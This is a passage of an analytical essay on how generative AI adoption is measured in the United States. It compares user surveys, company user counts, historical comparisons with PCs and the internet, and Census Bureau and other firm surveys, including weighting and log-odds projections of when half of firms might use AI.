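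About seven in ten non-users in Pew's survey thought it unlikely that they would use a chatbot in the next 12 months. Lack of interest was a major reason for 60% of non-users, while fewer than a third gave not knowing how to use one as a major reason. Better models might win over the many non-users who worry about accuracy, but it is less clear whether they would attract people who are not interested.

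Yet 60% of adults told Pew that they read the AI summaries at the top of search results. Some of them must be among the 51% who say they do not use chatbots. Pew's 49% figure for chatbot use therefore leaves out some people who read text from a generative model without choosing to use one.

Epoch AI asks about a shorter period. In March 2026 it polled 2,021 adults with the survey company Ipsos, and half had used an AI service in the past week (*AI is a common workplace tool*, 2026). Some of these services, such as Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, are built into other products. Epoch AI asked anyone who picked one of these how they had reached it, to help check that they had used the AI and not just the product around it (*Polling on AI usage*, 2026).

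SSRS's *AI Usage in America* (2026) puts past-week use at 65% in May, two months later. In the RPS, use for any purpose grew by only about 4 points between the first and second quarters, so growth is unlikely to explain the 15-point gap. Differences in sampling and in how the pollsters asked about each service are more likely causes.

### What companies count

Companies count activity in their own records, so their figures do not depend on users' memory. They normally count an account as a weekly user if it was used at least once in seven days, and as a monthly user if it was used at least once in a month.

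ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu's *ChatGPT has more than 800 million weekly active users, says Altman* (2025). OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported a total of 1.2 billion weekly users for September 2026. A month later, Google's parent company, Alphabet, said the Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users, up from 650 million a year before, according to PPC Land's *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn, Alphabet says* (2026).

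The two companies' latest totals look similar, but Google's includes people who open Gemini only once a month, most of whom a weekly count would miss. Google would have to publish a weekly figure for a fair comparison.

Adding the companies' totals together would overstate the number of people who use AI, because many people use more than one service. In Epoch AI's March poll, Ipsos (2026) found that 31% of US adults had used ChatGPT in the past week, 21% Gemini, 11% Copilot, 8% Meta AI, 5% Grok and 3% Claude. With the smaller services, the shares add up to more than 80%, although only half of adults had used any service at all. A person with separate accounts for home and work may also be counted twice in one company's total.

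User counts may also include people who used a tool by accident. Meta has reported 1 billion monthly users for Meta AI, which it built into WhatsApp, Messenger and Instagram. Epoch AI's *The changing drivers of LLM adoption* (2025) warns that an unknown number of them may have triggered it once by mistake.

Worldwide totals also don't show where the growth comes from. At the end of 2025, India had more than twice as many ChatGPT users as the United States, so a company's total can keep rising while use in the United States levels off. A slowdown at one company may only mean that people are trying another. Between August and November 2025, ChatGPT's monthly users grew by 5% and Gemini's by about 30%.

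### Work and private life

In *How People Use ChatGPT* (2025), Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI classified a sample of conversations and found that messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total in mid-2024 to more than 70% a year later. Messages about work also increased, but more slowly. The study covered consumer accounts, not the business accounts that employers buy, where most messages are presumably about work.

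Surveys of people show a more even split between work and personal use. In Epoch AI's March poll, half of the employed people who had used AI in the past week used it at least as much for work as for personal tasks. The share was 38% among people on free plans, 58% among those who paid for a subscription themselves and 76% among those whose employer paid. Epoch AI notes that causation could go in either direction, since heavy users may ask their employers for a subscription.

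Counting messages gives different results from counting people. The RPS counts someone who asks a chatbot nine questions about cooking and one about a spreadsheet for work as a user both at work and outside it, but 90% of that person's messages are unrelated to work. Conversation records also contain nothing about people who don't use the service, and they rarely include the user's job. Without that information, a lawyer who polishes a contract and a scientist who polishes a paper both look like editors. Bick and colleagues found a sign of this problem in OpenAI's chats, more than 15% of which were categorized as editing written material, although only 2.4% of workers have jobs that officially include that task.

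Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* lists newer records, including ChatGPT histories from December 2022 to December 2025 shared by 5,000 Americans who were still using it in 2026. The histories leave out people who had stopped using ChatGPT, so they probably overstate how long people keep using it.

Much of the use of AI at work began without employers providing it. In a late-2025 poll by Epoch AI and Blue Rose Research, 36% of past-week users had used AI to help with work, but only 18% said that their job gave them access to a chatbot. A count of companies with AI subscriptions would therefore miss many people who use AI at work. By July 2026, some workers were using AI in place of other people. Epoch AI asked 1,106 employed adults about ten tasks, and one in five said that AI now did all or nearly all of at least one task that they or their team used to give to a coworker or contractor.

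### Differences between workers and between countries

People with similar jobs differ widely in their use of generative AI. In Bick and colleagues' data from August 2025 to May 2026, more than 20% of workers used it in each of four out of five occupations, but the share was above 70% in only one occupation in six and did not reach 70% for any single task. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that age, education and sex explain little of the variation in how many tasks people use it for. Experience seems to matter more, since people who had used generative AI for at least six months used it for more of their tasks.

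These workers mostly had access to the same chatbots, so the differences between them fit the diffusion-first claim that people and organisations set the pace. But if experience leads people to find more uses, current users will use AI more even without better models. Alternatively, people who find AI useful may be the ones who keep using it.

*Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) combines surveys from 2025 and 2026 and finds large gaps in generative AI adoption between the United States and Europe, and among European countries. Differences in the kinds of workers and firms in each country account for an important part of these gaps. Adoption is also closely linked to how firms manage their staff and whether they encourage the use of AI, though this could be partly because firms with more to gain from AI encourage it more.

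*Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) points out that workers report higher adoption in the United States than in Europe, but surveys of firms show the opposite.

### Judging a claim about user numbers

Much of the spread among the American surveys of 2026 comes from differences in who was asked, what period the question covered and what counted as use. A reader needs these details to interpret any new figure.

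| Survey | Who was asked | Period | What counted as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSRS, May | All adults | Past week | Any AI platform | 65% |
| Bick and colleagues, Q2 | Adults 18–64 | None given | Generative AI for any purpose | 62% |
| U.S. Census Bureau, March | Workers | None given | AI for any of 11 work tasks | 55% |
| Gallup, August | Employees | A few times a year or more | AI in their role | 53% |
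| Epoch AI, March | All adults | Past week | Any AI service | 50% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, February | All adults | None given | Chatbots | 49% |
| Bick and colleagues, Q2 | Employed adults 18–64 | None given | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
| Gallup, August | Employees | Daily | AI in their role | 16% |

The same checks prevent false trends. USAFacts' *How many Americans are using AI* gives a figure of 57% from the Census Bureau's June 2025 household survey, which asked adults whether anyone in their household had used AI for any purpose in the past two months. The 55% figure from March 2026 covers only workers' own use on the job, so the two figures don't show that adoption stalled. OpenAI's rise from 800 million to 1.2 billion weekly users likewise compares ChatGPT alone with the company's total, so some of the increase may come from its other products.

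## Comparing the speed with personal computers and the internet

CCIA (2025), a trade association for technology companies, described generative AI as the most rapidly adopted general-purpose technology in history. General-purpose technologies are those that, like electricity, have uses across most of the economy. CCIA reported that about three in five American adults had used generative AI less than three years after its release. That number is plausible, since Bick, Blandin and Deming (2025), in *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025*, found that 54.6% of people aged 18 to 64 were using it by August 2025. But whether this is a record depends a good deal on when we say each technology began and what we count as adopting it.

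### Lining up the launch dates

In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI*, Bick and colleagues compare the share of people using each technology a similar number of years after its first mass-market product came out.

| Technology | Start of the clock | Source of the adoption figures |
|---|---|---|
| Personal computer | August 1981, when IBM released its PC | Computer questions in the Current Population Survey, 1984–2003 |
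| Internet | April 1995, when it opened to commercial traffic | The same survey, 2001–2009, and the International Telecommunication Union, 1995–2021 |
| Generative AI | November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT | The Real-Time Population Survey (RPS), from August 2024 |

Bick and colleagues date personal computers from the IBM PC, the first computer to sell more than a million units, and generative AI from ChatGPT, the first generative AI model that eventually sold a million subscriptions. The internet had no single product, so they used the month in which the National Science Foundation, a US agency that funds research, retired its NSFNET network and let the internet carry commercial traffic. They disclose that they based the dates partly on ChatGPT's answers.

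In 1984 the Current Population Survey, the government's main labour-market survey, asked workers whether they directly used a computer for their job. Forty years later the economists asked nearly the same question about generative AI, and this similar wording is the best feature of their method. The internet figures are rougher, because the International Telecommunication Union, a United Nations agency, estimates use from subscriber data and covers people of all ages. Still, its figures closely match the government survey in the years when both exist.

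The next table gives the results, including the economists' original and corrected estimates for generative AI.

| Type of use | Generative AI after about two years, first estimate | Corrected estimates, August and November 2024 | PC after three years | Internet after two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any | 39.6% | 44.6% and 46.3% | 20% | 20% |
| At work | 26.5% | 33.3% and 31.0% | 25% | No separate figure |
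| Outside work | 33.7% | 36.0% and 39.3% | 5% | No separate figure |

In the first estimates, generative AI's lead over the PC in adoption came almost entirely from use outside work. The internet took about five years to reach 40% of people, and the PC took about twelve.

Younger, better-educated and better-paid workers were the first to take up both PCs and generative AI, and the occupations with the highest PC use in 1984 mostly had the highest generative AI use in 2024. But women were more likely than men to use PCs in 1984, largely because so many secretaries used computers, while men are more likely to use generative AI. PC use also varied more across occupations. More than half of workers used a PC in three of the twelve occupation groups, and fewer than a tenth did in two. Generative AI use was between 15% and 50% in every group.

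### From "as fast as" to "faster than"

In February 2025, Bick and colleagues wrote that people had taken up generative AI at work as fast as they had taken up the PC. In the version they published in *Management Science* in 2026, they wrote that people had taken up AI at work faster than the PC, and they raised their estimate of overall AI use in late 2024 from nearly 40% to 45%.

The increase comes from a later correction to the same August and November 2024 interviews, which had asked about awareness before use. The correction makes the comparison with the PC fairer, since the 1984 survey asked about use first. It assumes that the results of an August 2025 experiment also apply to the 2024 interviews. Bick and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that, under the original question order, 79.4% of people said they had heard of generative AI in August 2024 and 79.6% did in August 2025.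 Since awareness barely changed, the bias probably didn't either.

The correction turned a near-tie at work into a lead of about seven points for generative AI, which had had a year less to spread. That is probably why the wording later changed. In a revision dated October 2025, Bick and colleagues already gave the 45% figure but still wrote "as fast as", though they may simply have forgotten to update the sentence.

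Newer data make the question easier. Allen gives about 41% for November 2025, which is the right figure to compare with the PC's 25% in 1984 because it comes three years after ChatGPT's release. With these starting dates, generative AI has spread much faster than the PC did. The St. Louis Fed's *New Survey Findings on AI Adoption and Its Effects on Employment* still uses the older wording, that generative AI is spreading as rapidly as PCs did in the 1980s.

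### Moving the starting dates

Three popular computers, the Apple II, the Commodore PET and the TRS-80, were on sale in 1977, four years before the IBM PC. Bick and colleagues acknowledge that measuring from 1977 would make PC adoption look slower. One could equally date generative AI from 2020, when OpenAI released GPT-3, a language model that mainly reached software developers.

A crude average speed of adoption is the share of workers using a technology divided by the years since its launch. The table uses shares of 24.6% for computers in 1984 and a corrected 31.0% for generative AI in November 2024.

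| Start of the clock | Years elapsed | Share of workers | Average gain per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apple II and its rivals, 1977 | 7 | 24.6% | 3.5 points |
| IBM PC, 1981 | 3 | 24.6% | 8.2 points |
| GPT-3, 2020 | 4 | 31.0% | 7.8 points |
| ChatGPT, 2022 | 2 | 31.0% | 15.5 points |

How fast generative AI spread relative to the personal computer depends on the products chosen as starting points, even though the workers' behavior is the same in each comparison. Counting from the release of ChatGPT and the Apple II, generative AI spread 4.4 times as quickly. Counting from GPT-3 and the IBM PC, it spread slightly more slowly. On the uncorrected figure of 26.5%, it would be clearly slower in this second comparison, at 6.6 points a year.

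The range narrows when both technologies are timed from the same kind of product. Generative AI spread about 1.9 times as fast as personal computers when both are timed from their mass-market products. If generative AI is timed from GPT-3 instead, personal computers should be timed from the Apple II, and the ratio is about 2.2. These are averages, and growth was not steady. After 1984, computer use at work took another 13 years to double.

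Generative AI's lead over the internet in overall use is less secure than its lead over the PC. Counting from GPT-3, generative AI took about four years to reach 45% of working-age adults, while the internet took about five years to reach 40%. Those speeds are close, although the internet had also existed for years before it carried commercial traffic.

Moving the start date further back soon stops making sense. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* discusses starting with transformers, the type of model behind today's chatbots, or even with language models in general, which would stretch the process over decades. It cites an account that Google was using transformers in its search engine, which has billions of users, before the current wave of generative AI. If that counted as adoption, most people with an internet connection would have adopted the technology without noticing, and the measure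 would no longer track decisions to use AI.

### No new machine to buy

A PC was expensive, and the internet required a modem and a subscription, but ChatGPT has a free version that runs on equipment people already own. Bick and colleagues accept that this is a likely reason for the speed of adoption outside work. They add that equal adoption rates at work need not mean equal benefits. This seems right to me, because an employer who paid for a computer in 1984 must have expected a good deal from it, while a worker can try a free chatbot expecting little.

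In the Harvard Gazette's *Generative AI embraced faster than internet, PCs*, David Deming called home computers and internet access "base layers" on which people could easily adopt something new. Generative AI therefore spread faster partly because the two earlier technologies in the chart had already spread, slowly, and given nearly everyone a screen and a connection.

Social media is a fairer comparison because it was also mostly free and ran on devices people already had. Goldschlag, writing for the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank, notes that the share of American adults using it rose from 5% in 2005 to over 40% in 2010. Pew found that 49% of adults were using chatbots in February 2026, a little over three years after ChatGPT's release. Generative AI still spread faster, but its lead over social media is much smaller than its lead over the home computer.

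### The chart of 100 million users

The best-known evidence for record speed is a chart on which ChatGPT reaches 100 million users in about two months, far sooner than Instagram, Spotify or Netflix. Narayanan and Kapoor call it perhaps the most misleading item in the debate. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they first object to the products chosen for comparison. Instagram, Facebook and Twitter tend to start slowly because they depend on network effects. They are of little use until a person's friends have joined, whereas a chatbot is useful to its first user on the first day. Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix launched with a limited catalogue and charged a subscription.

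They also object that a two-month window is long enough for curious people to try a much-discussed product, but not for anyone to reorganize their work around it. Threads, a social network that Meta launched to Instagram's existing users, grew at least as fast as ChatGPT and then turned out to be "something of a dud".

According to Narayanan and Kapoor, ChatGPT had only grown from 100 million to 200 million users a year later, so growth slowed soon after the period the chart covers. That is a fair criticism of the chart, but growth picked up again. Epoch AI's figures show 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025, though the two sources may define a user differently. Curiosity can explain the first two months, but it doesn't explain very well a more than fourfold rise that began over a year after launch.

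### Faster than the trend

New technologies generally spread faster than they used to, so generative AI may have outpaced the PC only because it is newer. Epoch AI tested this with data on American households and products such as electricity, telephones and microwave ovens. Electricity took around four decades to reach 70% of households, and the telephone took about six. Epoch AI fitted a line to the products that reached 70%, and on that line the typical time to get there fell from about 40 years in 1900 to about 17 in 2000.

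If the trend held through 2022, a product launched that year, as ChatGPT was, would take about 8 years to reach 10%, 10.5 years to reach 30% and 12 years to reach 50%. Epoch AI estimates that 10% of Americans were using ChatGPT every week just under two years after its launch, and 30% about six months after that.

Epoch AI's estimate of when ChatGPT reached 30% use in the United States looks too early. Epoch had no direct count of American users, so it multiplied ChatGPT's worldwide total by the American share of visits to ChatGPT's website. In Epoch's own poll of March 2026, weekly use of ChatGPT was only 31%. Using the poll instead of the estimate hardly weakens the argument, because ChatGPT would still have reached 30% in a little over three years, about a third of the time that the trend predicts.

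The trend is less reliable. It is based on a small set of products, mostly consumer electronics, and leaves out any that had not reached 70% of households by 2005, including the internet. It also counts households, while the AI figures count people. A trend fitted to appliances cannot show how quickly free software should spread, so the comparison with social media is still needed. Generative AI was faster in both comparisons, so it is safe to say that people gained access to it and tried it unusually fast. Calling it the fastest in history is harder to defend, given Threads and the choice of starting dates.

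Since both accounts allow for quick trial of a cheap chatbot, this should move a reader's odds between them very little.

### A weekly question and a computer on every desk

The comparison with the PC relies on yes-or-no survey questions about use, so someone who asks a chatbot one question a week counts the same as a secretary who typed at a computer all day in 1984. The 1984 survey did not include a question on how often people used their computers, so nobody can correct for this directly.

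Comparing only daily use could change the result, as a rough calculation shows. Gallup found that 16% of employees used AI daily in August 2026, nearly four years after ChatGPT's release. In 1984, three years after the IBM PC's release, 24.6% of workers used a computer. If at least two thirds of them used it every day, daily use was higher for computers than for AI, even though the PC had been out for less time. The two-thirds share is a guess, but a plausible one for people whose employers had bought them a computer.

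Epoch AI found mixed evidence that people were using AI more heavily. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2024 that the company was handling 50 times as many tokens, the fragments of text that models process, as about a year earlier. ChatGPT's users had grown only about threefold, so the volume per user may have risen by as much as 20 times. Some of that increase could come from longer answers rather than more questions. But the share of users who paid fell from about 5.5% in January 2024 to 4% in April 2025, because the number of free users grew faster.

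Paying customers switched quickly to better models. On OpenRouter, a service through which developers buy access to many companies' models, nearly all use of Anthropic's models moved to the newest one within two months. Epoch AI compares this to people updating their iPhones. A developer who already has a working product can change models without reorganising anything, so this speed is weak evidence of how quickly firms that have yet to build AI into their work will do so. Epoch AI leaves open whether regulation, lack of know-how and the need to restructure organisations will slow the next stage of adoption.

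The slowest examples in the history of technology come from measures of that next stage. Goldschlag cites research showing that electric motors took 45 years from their first use in a factory to reach 78% of capacity. The first industrial robot entered use in 1961, and 60 years later only 12% of American manufacturing establishments used robots. These figures measure how much of production had switched to a technology, not how many people had ever used it. A survey in the motor's early years might have found many factory workers who used electricity in some way, even though their buildings were still laid out around a steam engine.

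## Counting the firms that use AI

Allen's note for the Federal Reserve compares three respectable American surveys from the last weeks of 2025. They found that 18% of firms used AI, 41% of workers used it, and 78% of the workforce had an employer that used it. People can cite the first figure to argue that adoption is slow, or the third to argue that it is nearly complete.

The 18% comes from the Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS), which the Census Bureau sends to employer businesses every two weeks. The 41% is the RPS figure for generative AI at work. The 78% comes from the Survey of Business Uncertainty (SBU), the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta's survey of business executives.

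### What each survey counts

The three measures can differ widely even if everyone answers correctly. In an invented example, one company has 1,000 employees, 400 of whom use a chatbot, and nine small firms have five employees each and don't use AI. The share of firms using AI is 10%, the share of workers using it is 38% (400 of 1,045), and the share of workers employed by a firm that uses it is 96% (1,000 of 1,045).

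The SBU figure should be higher than the RPS figure because it counts all of a firm's employees once the firm has adopted AI. The SBU also has an estimate for large language models alone, which is closer to the RPS definition of generative AI. That estimate was 54%, only 13 points above the RPS, and Allen thinks the difference in counting explains much of the gap. The BTOS figure is far below the other two, which is harder to explain.

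### Weighting by firms and by jobs

An average over firms can count each firm once (*firm-weighted*) or in proportion to its number of workers (*employment-weighted*). Employment-weighting gives a higher rate of AI use because nearly all American firms are small, but large firms have most of the jobs and use AI more.

The table combines Allen's figures for firm sizes with BTOS rates from October 2026. Each rate is an average over six surveys. *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (Willison, 2026) charts these averages from the Census Bureau's files. It gives four rates for firms with fewer than 50 workers, between 21.1% and 23.8%, and the table uses 23% for the whole group.

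| Workers in firm | Share of firms | Share of jobs | Firms using AI | Points added to firm-weighted rate | Points added to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 23% | 21.9 | 6.1 |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 27.9% | 0.7 | 2.1 |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 33.5% | 0.5 | 3.2 |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 40.7% | 0.4 | 22.9 |
| All firms | 100% | 100% | | about 23% | about 34% |

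Based on the same answers, 23% of firms use AI, and those firms account for 34% of jobs. The largest firms contribute less than half a percentage point to the share of firms but almost 23 points to the share of jobs.

The 34% is probably too low, because the calculation treats every firm with at least 250 workers alike. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, uses individual answers to weight each firm by its own size. It estimates that 18% of firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, or 32% when weighted by employment. The weighted figure is close to 34% even though the national rate was then well below its October 2026 level. Very large firms raise the weighted figure. In information, finance and professional services, 50% to 60% of them used AI.

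Weighting therefore raises the BTOS rate from 18% to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 points between it and the SBU. Differences in samples and in the unit counted, which Allen considers the most important cause of the gap, explain why the BTOS is lower than the RPS but do not seem large enough to explain the SBU's 78%. The SBU's published rate that counts each responding firm once was still 69.4%. Larger firms are over-represented in the SBU, but firms with the same mix of sizes would have a rate of only about 31% at the BTOS rates in the table. Most of the gap must come from the questions and the people who answered them.

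### Wording, respondents and the pressure to say yes

The BTOS has one question on current AI use, which covers the previous two weeks and gives a few examples in brackets. The Atlanta Fed instead gave executives a list of seven kinds of technology, including robotics, autonomous vehicles, image processing and "other". A manufacturer with a robot arm might tick robotics on the list and still answer no to a general question about AI. The Census Bureau's list of 11 tasks raised its count of workers in the same way.

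The long list cannot be the whole explanation, since the SBU's 54% for language models alone is still far above 32%. Allen suggests that BTOS respondents may think the question refers to substantial use. Until late 2025, the survey asked about AI in "producing goods or services", wording the Bureau chose to exclude trivial uses.

The SBU surveys senior executives, who should know what their firms have bought. Some BTOS respondents know less, and 10% to 11% of them answered "do not know" at the end of 2025. The Bureau includes those answers in the total when it calculates percentages. Excluding them would raise the AI use rate from 18% to only about 20%, and if all those firms used AI, the rate would be about 29%. Respondents who answer no because they are unaware of their firm's AI use are a bigger problem. A manager may answer no because the company has no AI project, even though the sales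 staff use a chatbot every day.

Social pressure could also affect the answers. When generative AI was new and companies worried about its security, employees had reason to keep quiet about using it. More recently, senior leaders have been under pressure to show that they are using AI to become more efficient, which could inflate surveys of executives in particular. Allen raises this as a possibility but gives no estimate of its size. "Firm Data on AI", which also surveyed executives, found a similarly high rate of 69% across the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. The similar results are weaker confirmation than two independent surveys would provide, because the Atlanta Fed took part in both and the same pressure would affect both.

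The BTOS is voluntary, and only about 20,000 of the roughly 200,000 businesses contacted each time responded at the end of 2025. According to the Census Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), statisticians adjust the weights for differences in response by state, industry and size. They cannot adjust for interest in technology. The BTOS therefore overstates adoption if owners who like new software are more likely to respond, and understates it if those owners are too busy to respond. The same uncertainty applies to the SBU, which had only 1,032 responses in November 2025.

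The three figures measure different things. Allen recommends the BTOS as the best source for the share of businesses that have adopted AI, and the RPS for the share of workers who use generative AI. He treats the SBU as a good upper bound on how many workers have access to AI tools at work.

### The Census Bureau's trend

The BTOS has asked about AI since September 2023, which makes it the longest-running frequent survey of AI adoption by American firms. Each year the Bureau samples about 1.2 million businesses and divides them into six panels. It contacts one panel every two weeks, so it reaches each business every 12 weeks. Because consecutive estimates come from different businesses, analysts often average six surveys to cover the whole sample.

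Under the original wording, adoption rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to nearly 10% in September 2025. Fortune (2025) attributes the 3.7% to large companies, but it is almost certainly the national rate, because the same series reaches 9.2% in the second quarter of 2025, while the article says adoption among large companies peaked at 14% that year. The September 2025 figure is inferred from Allen, who reports that adoption grew by 68%, or 3.9 percentage points, over the year to that month, which implies a rise from about 5.7% to 9.6%.

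Poleg's *Business AI adoption accelerated before the survey changed* fits two straight lines to the series and finds that growth sped up from 1.2 to 4.4 points a year around August 2024. A computer search picked the date that fitted best, so the result doesn't prove that something happened that month.

### The first break, November 2025

In November 2025 the Bureau replaced "producing goods or services" with "any of its business functions" in its question about AI use. Interviews had shown that some respondents thought the old question did not apply to them because they did not see their business as producing goods or services. Others first answered no and then described using AI for hiring, accounting or project management.

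Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption* quotes these findings. Its author, the economist Ara Kharazian, had argued for almost a year that the official rate was implausibly low. He also spoke to a Census economist who opposed the change because it meant restarting the series.

Measured adoption nearly doubled after the survey's wording changed. A government shutdown had stopped the survey between October 1 and November 13, so there are no estimates for the weeks between the two wordings, and the Bureau did not test both wordings side by side on the same firms. Some of the increase may be real growth over those weeks, but growth at the old pace would account for less than one percentage point.

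Multiplying all the old figures by about 1.8 would not repair the series, because the size of the jump varied a great deal between industries. Allen found a jump of 47% (10.6 points) in professional services and 159% (7.5 points) in manufacturing. Manufacturers produce goods, so few of them can have thought the old question did not apply. A likelier explanation is that much of their AI was used in the office, away from the production line.

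The new series began at 17.3% and reached 24.6% in less than a year. The table gives some of the estimates, and Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, by a consultant who works on AI in healthcare, lists them all.

| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI in any business function |
|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 | 17.3% |
| January 25, 2026 | 18.9% |
| February 8, 2026 | 17.5% |
| April 5, 2026 | 19.8% |
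| June 28, 2026 | 21.7% |
| August 23, 2026 | 23.2% |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% |
| *"AI" becomes "Super Intelligence"* | |
| October 18, 2026 | 24.2% |
| November 1, 2026 | 25.0% |

Kent dates each estimate by the end of the two weeks that the question covers, while the Census Bureau often uses the end of the collection period, two weeks later, so the same estimate can appear under two dates. For example, the Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* gives 19.8% for the survey that closed on May 3, 2026, which matches Kent's figure for April 19.

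Single surveys are noisy. The rate fell by 1.4 points between late January and early February and had recovered by March, but thousands of firms are unlikely to have stopped using AI for a month. The rise over the whole period is much larger than these movements.

The Bureau also asks businesses whether they expect to use AI within six months, and so far their answers have predicted actual use well. At the start of 2025, around 9% expected to use AI, and about that share were using it by the end of June. In the survey's AI supplement, which covered November 2025 to January 2026, firms' answers implied a rate of 22% six months later. The actual rate in July 2026 was between 21.5% and 21.8%.

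The diffusion-first account predicts that regulated industries will adopt AI more slowly, and the BTOS gives that prediction little support. In the survey that closed in early May, 33.9% of finance and insurance firms used AI, compared with about 14% of retailers. The rate in health care and social assistance has been above the national average since November 2025, although Kent Applied finds that the lead, averaged over 12 weeks, shrank from 2.9 to 1.8 percentage points. But the survey question covers AI use in "any business function", so a clinic that uses AI to write its newsletter counts the same as one that uses it to read scans. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument concerned uses in which a mistake has serious consequences, and the answers don't separate those from other uses.

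### The second break, October 2026

On October 19, 2026, the Bureau began asking whether a business used "Super Intelligence or SI (formerly referred to as Artificial Intelligence or AI)", a name change required by Executive Order 14434. Willison noticed the change while looking up the question's wording in the Bureau's files. In this question, "Super Intelligence" means any AI, including a customer-service chatbot, rather than the far more capable systems in *AI 2027*.

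The examples in the question also changed, from general terms such as machine learning and voice recognition to business uses such as data analysis, marketing, coding, and forecasting prices. More familiar examples might lead more firms to say yes, but the unfamiliar name might confuse people or make them think of something more advanced than the software they use.

The first two estimates under the new name were 24.2% and 25.0%. If the earlier growth of about 0.3 points per survey had continued, they would have been about 24.9% and 25.2%, so any effect on the share of firms answering yes looks small. According to IBTimes UK's *More US Businesses Say They 'Do Not Know' Whether They Use AI* (2026), "Do not know" answers rose to 13.9%, but nobody has established that the new name caused the increase. If some firms that would have said yes to "AI" are now unsure, the published rate will understate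 adoption. In either case, the fall from 24.6% to 24.2% is not good evidence that firms were abandoning AI.

### Apollo's chart of large firms

Such a reading had attracted wide attention in September 2025, when the chief economist of Apollo, an investment company, published a chart of BTOS adoption by firm size. Apollo's *AI Adoption Rate Trending Down for Large Companies* concluded that the data were "starting to show a slowdown" among companies with more than 250 employees. Their adoption rate, averaged over six surveys, had fallen from about 14% to 12%. Fortune called the drop a reversal after a steep climb.

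The fall may be more than noise. Firms of that size made up about 2.2% of BTOS responses at the end of 2025, or about 440 firms per survey. In a random sample of 440, a rate of 13% has a margin of error of about 3 points, and averaging six surveys reduces it to about 1.3. A two-point drop is somewhat more than chance would usually produce, though the survey's weighting makes the real margins wider.

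The decline may also have come from a change in the sample. The Census Bureau replaced all the businesses in the survey on July 14, 2025, and the large-firm rate peaked that month. By late August, about half of the six surveys in the average came from the new sample. If its large firms used AI a little less than those they replaced, the average would have fallen for several weeks even if no company had changed its use of AI. This is only a guess based on the timing, but Apollo's post did not mention the new sample.

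Some of the slowdown may have been real. Allen found that growth had weakened around the second quarter of 2025 in most of the large industries he examined, with finance the main exception. But the decline did not become a trend. The shutdown and the new wording soon interrupted the series, so it is unknown how far the old measure would have fallen. When six surveys with the broader question were available in early 2026, about 30% of large firms reported using AI. In October 2026, 40.7% did.

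AI use rose later among small firms. Between December 2025 and May 2026, the Census Bureau found increases among firms with at least 20 workers but no significant change among smaller ones. By October, every size class was above 21% in Willison's averages, and firms with one to four workers, at 23.3%, were slightly ahead of those with five to 19. Someone who looked only at small firms in May could have repeated Apollo's mistake.

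### When half of firms might use AI

Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve that starts slowly, steepens, and flattens as non-users become scarce. A straight line drawn through the percentages ignores this shape. It is better to convert each share into *log-odds*:

log-odds = ln(share ÷ (1 − share))

At 50% the log-odds are zero, and a simple S-curve that ends at 100% becomes a straight line. For the period with the broader wording:

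- November 16, 2025: ln(0.173 ÷ 0.827) = −1.56
- October 4, 2026: ln(0.246 ÷ 0.754) = −1.12
- Growth: 0.44 in 322 days, or about 0.50 a year
- Time left until 50%: 1.12 ÷ 0.50 = about 2.2 years

At that pace, half of American firms would be using AI around the start of 2029. Other reasonable choices move the date by several months.

| Assumption | When half of firms would use AI |
|---|---|
| Log-odds growth from April to October 2026 only (0.56 a year) | Autumn 2028 |
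| Log-odds growth over the whole period (0.50 a year) | Around the start of 2029 |
| Log-odds growth from November 2025 to April 2026 only (0.43 a year) | Spring 2029 |
| Straight line (8.3 points a year) | Autumn 2029 |
| S-curve that levels off at 60% of firms | End of 2029 |

These dates are close together only because each assumes that growth over less than a year will continue for two or three more, so they are not forecasts. Nobody knows how many firms will ever want AI, and adoption could level off below 50%. The arrival of Aschenbrenner's drop-in remote worker could bring the 50% date forward, while a recession or a scandal over leaked data could delay it. The measured date could also shift if the Bureau changes its question a third time.

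Reaching 50% of firms would also be less important than it sounds. Large firms are ahead, so firms using AI would employ half of all workers before then, perhaps around the start of 2028 if the employment-weighted rate grew at the same pace. And a bakery that had used a chatbot once in the previous two weeks would count in full towards the 50%.

### Counting firms that pay

Payment records can be used to measure AI adoption without asking people what their firm does. Ramp, a spending-management platform, publishes an index based on its customers' transactions. It counts a business as an adopter in any month it paid for an AI product or service. The adoption rate was 55.9% in September 2026 (Benaich, 2026, *AI adoption in 2026*) and 56.8% in October (Kharazian, 2026, *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1*).

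The index misses free tools, AI features inside other software, and anything a company buys without going through Ramp. It is still more than twice as high as the BTOS figure, which counts any use, paid or not. This is probably because Ramp's customers are unlike other American firms. The index covers more than 85,000 businesses, but all of them have chosen a modern spending platform, and firms like that are probably also quicker to buy AI.

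FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) overstates the result when it says that "more than half of all businesses" paid for AI, because the figure covers only Ramp's customers. Ramp's own headlines make the same mistake, and Kharazian used the index as evidence that the Census Bureau was undercounting. The Bureau's interviews confirmed that he was right about the survey question's wording. But after the wording changed, Ramp's figure of 46.6% for December 2025 was still about 29 points above the BTOS figure, so the wording explained only a small part of the difference.

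A payment also shows little about how much a firm uses AI, since Ramp's index counts a firm with one forgotten subscription the same as a firm that has rebuilt its software department around agents.

### McKinsey's nine in ten

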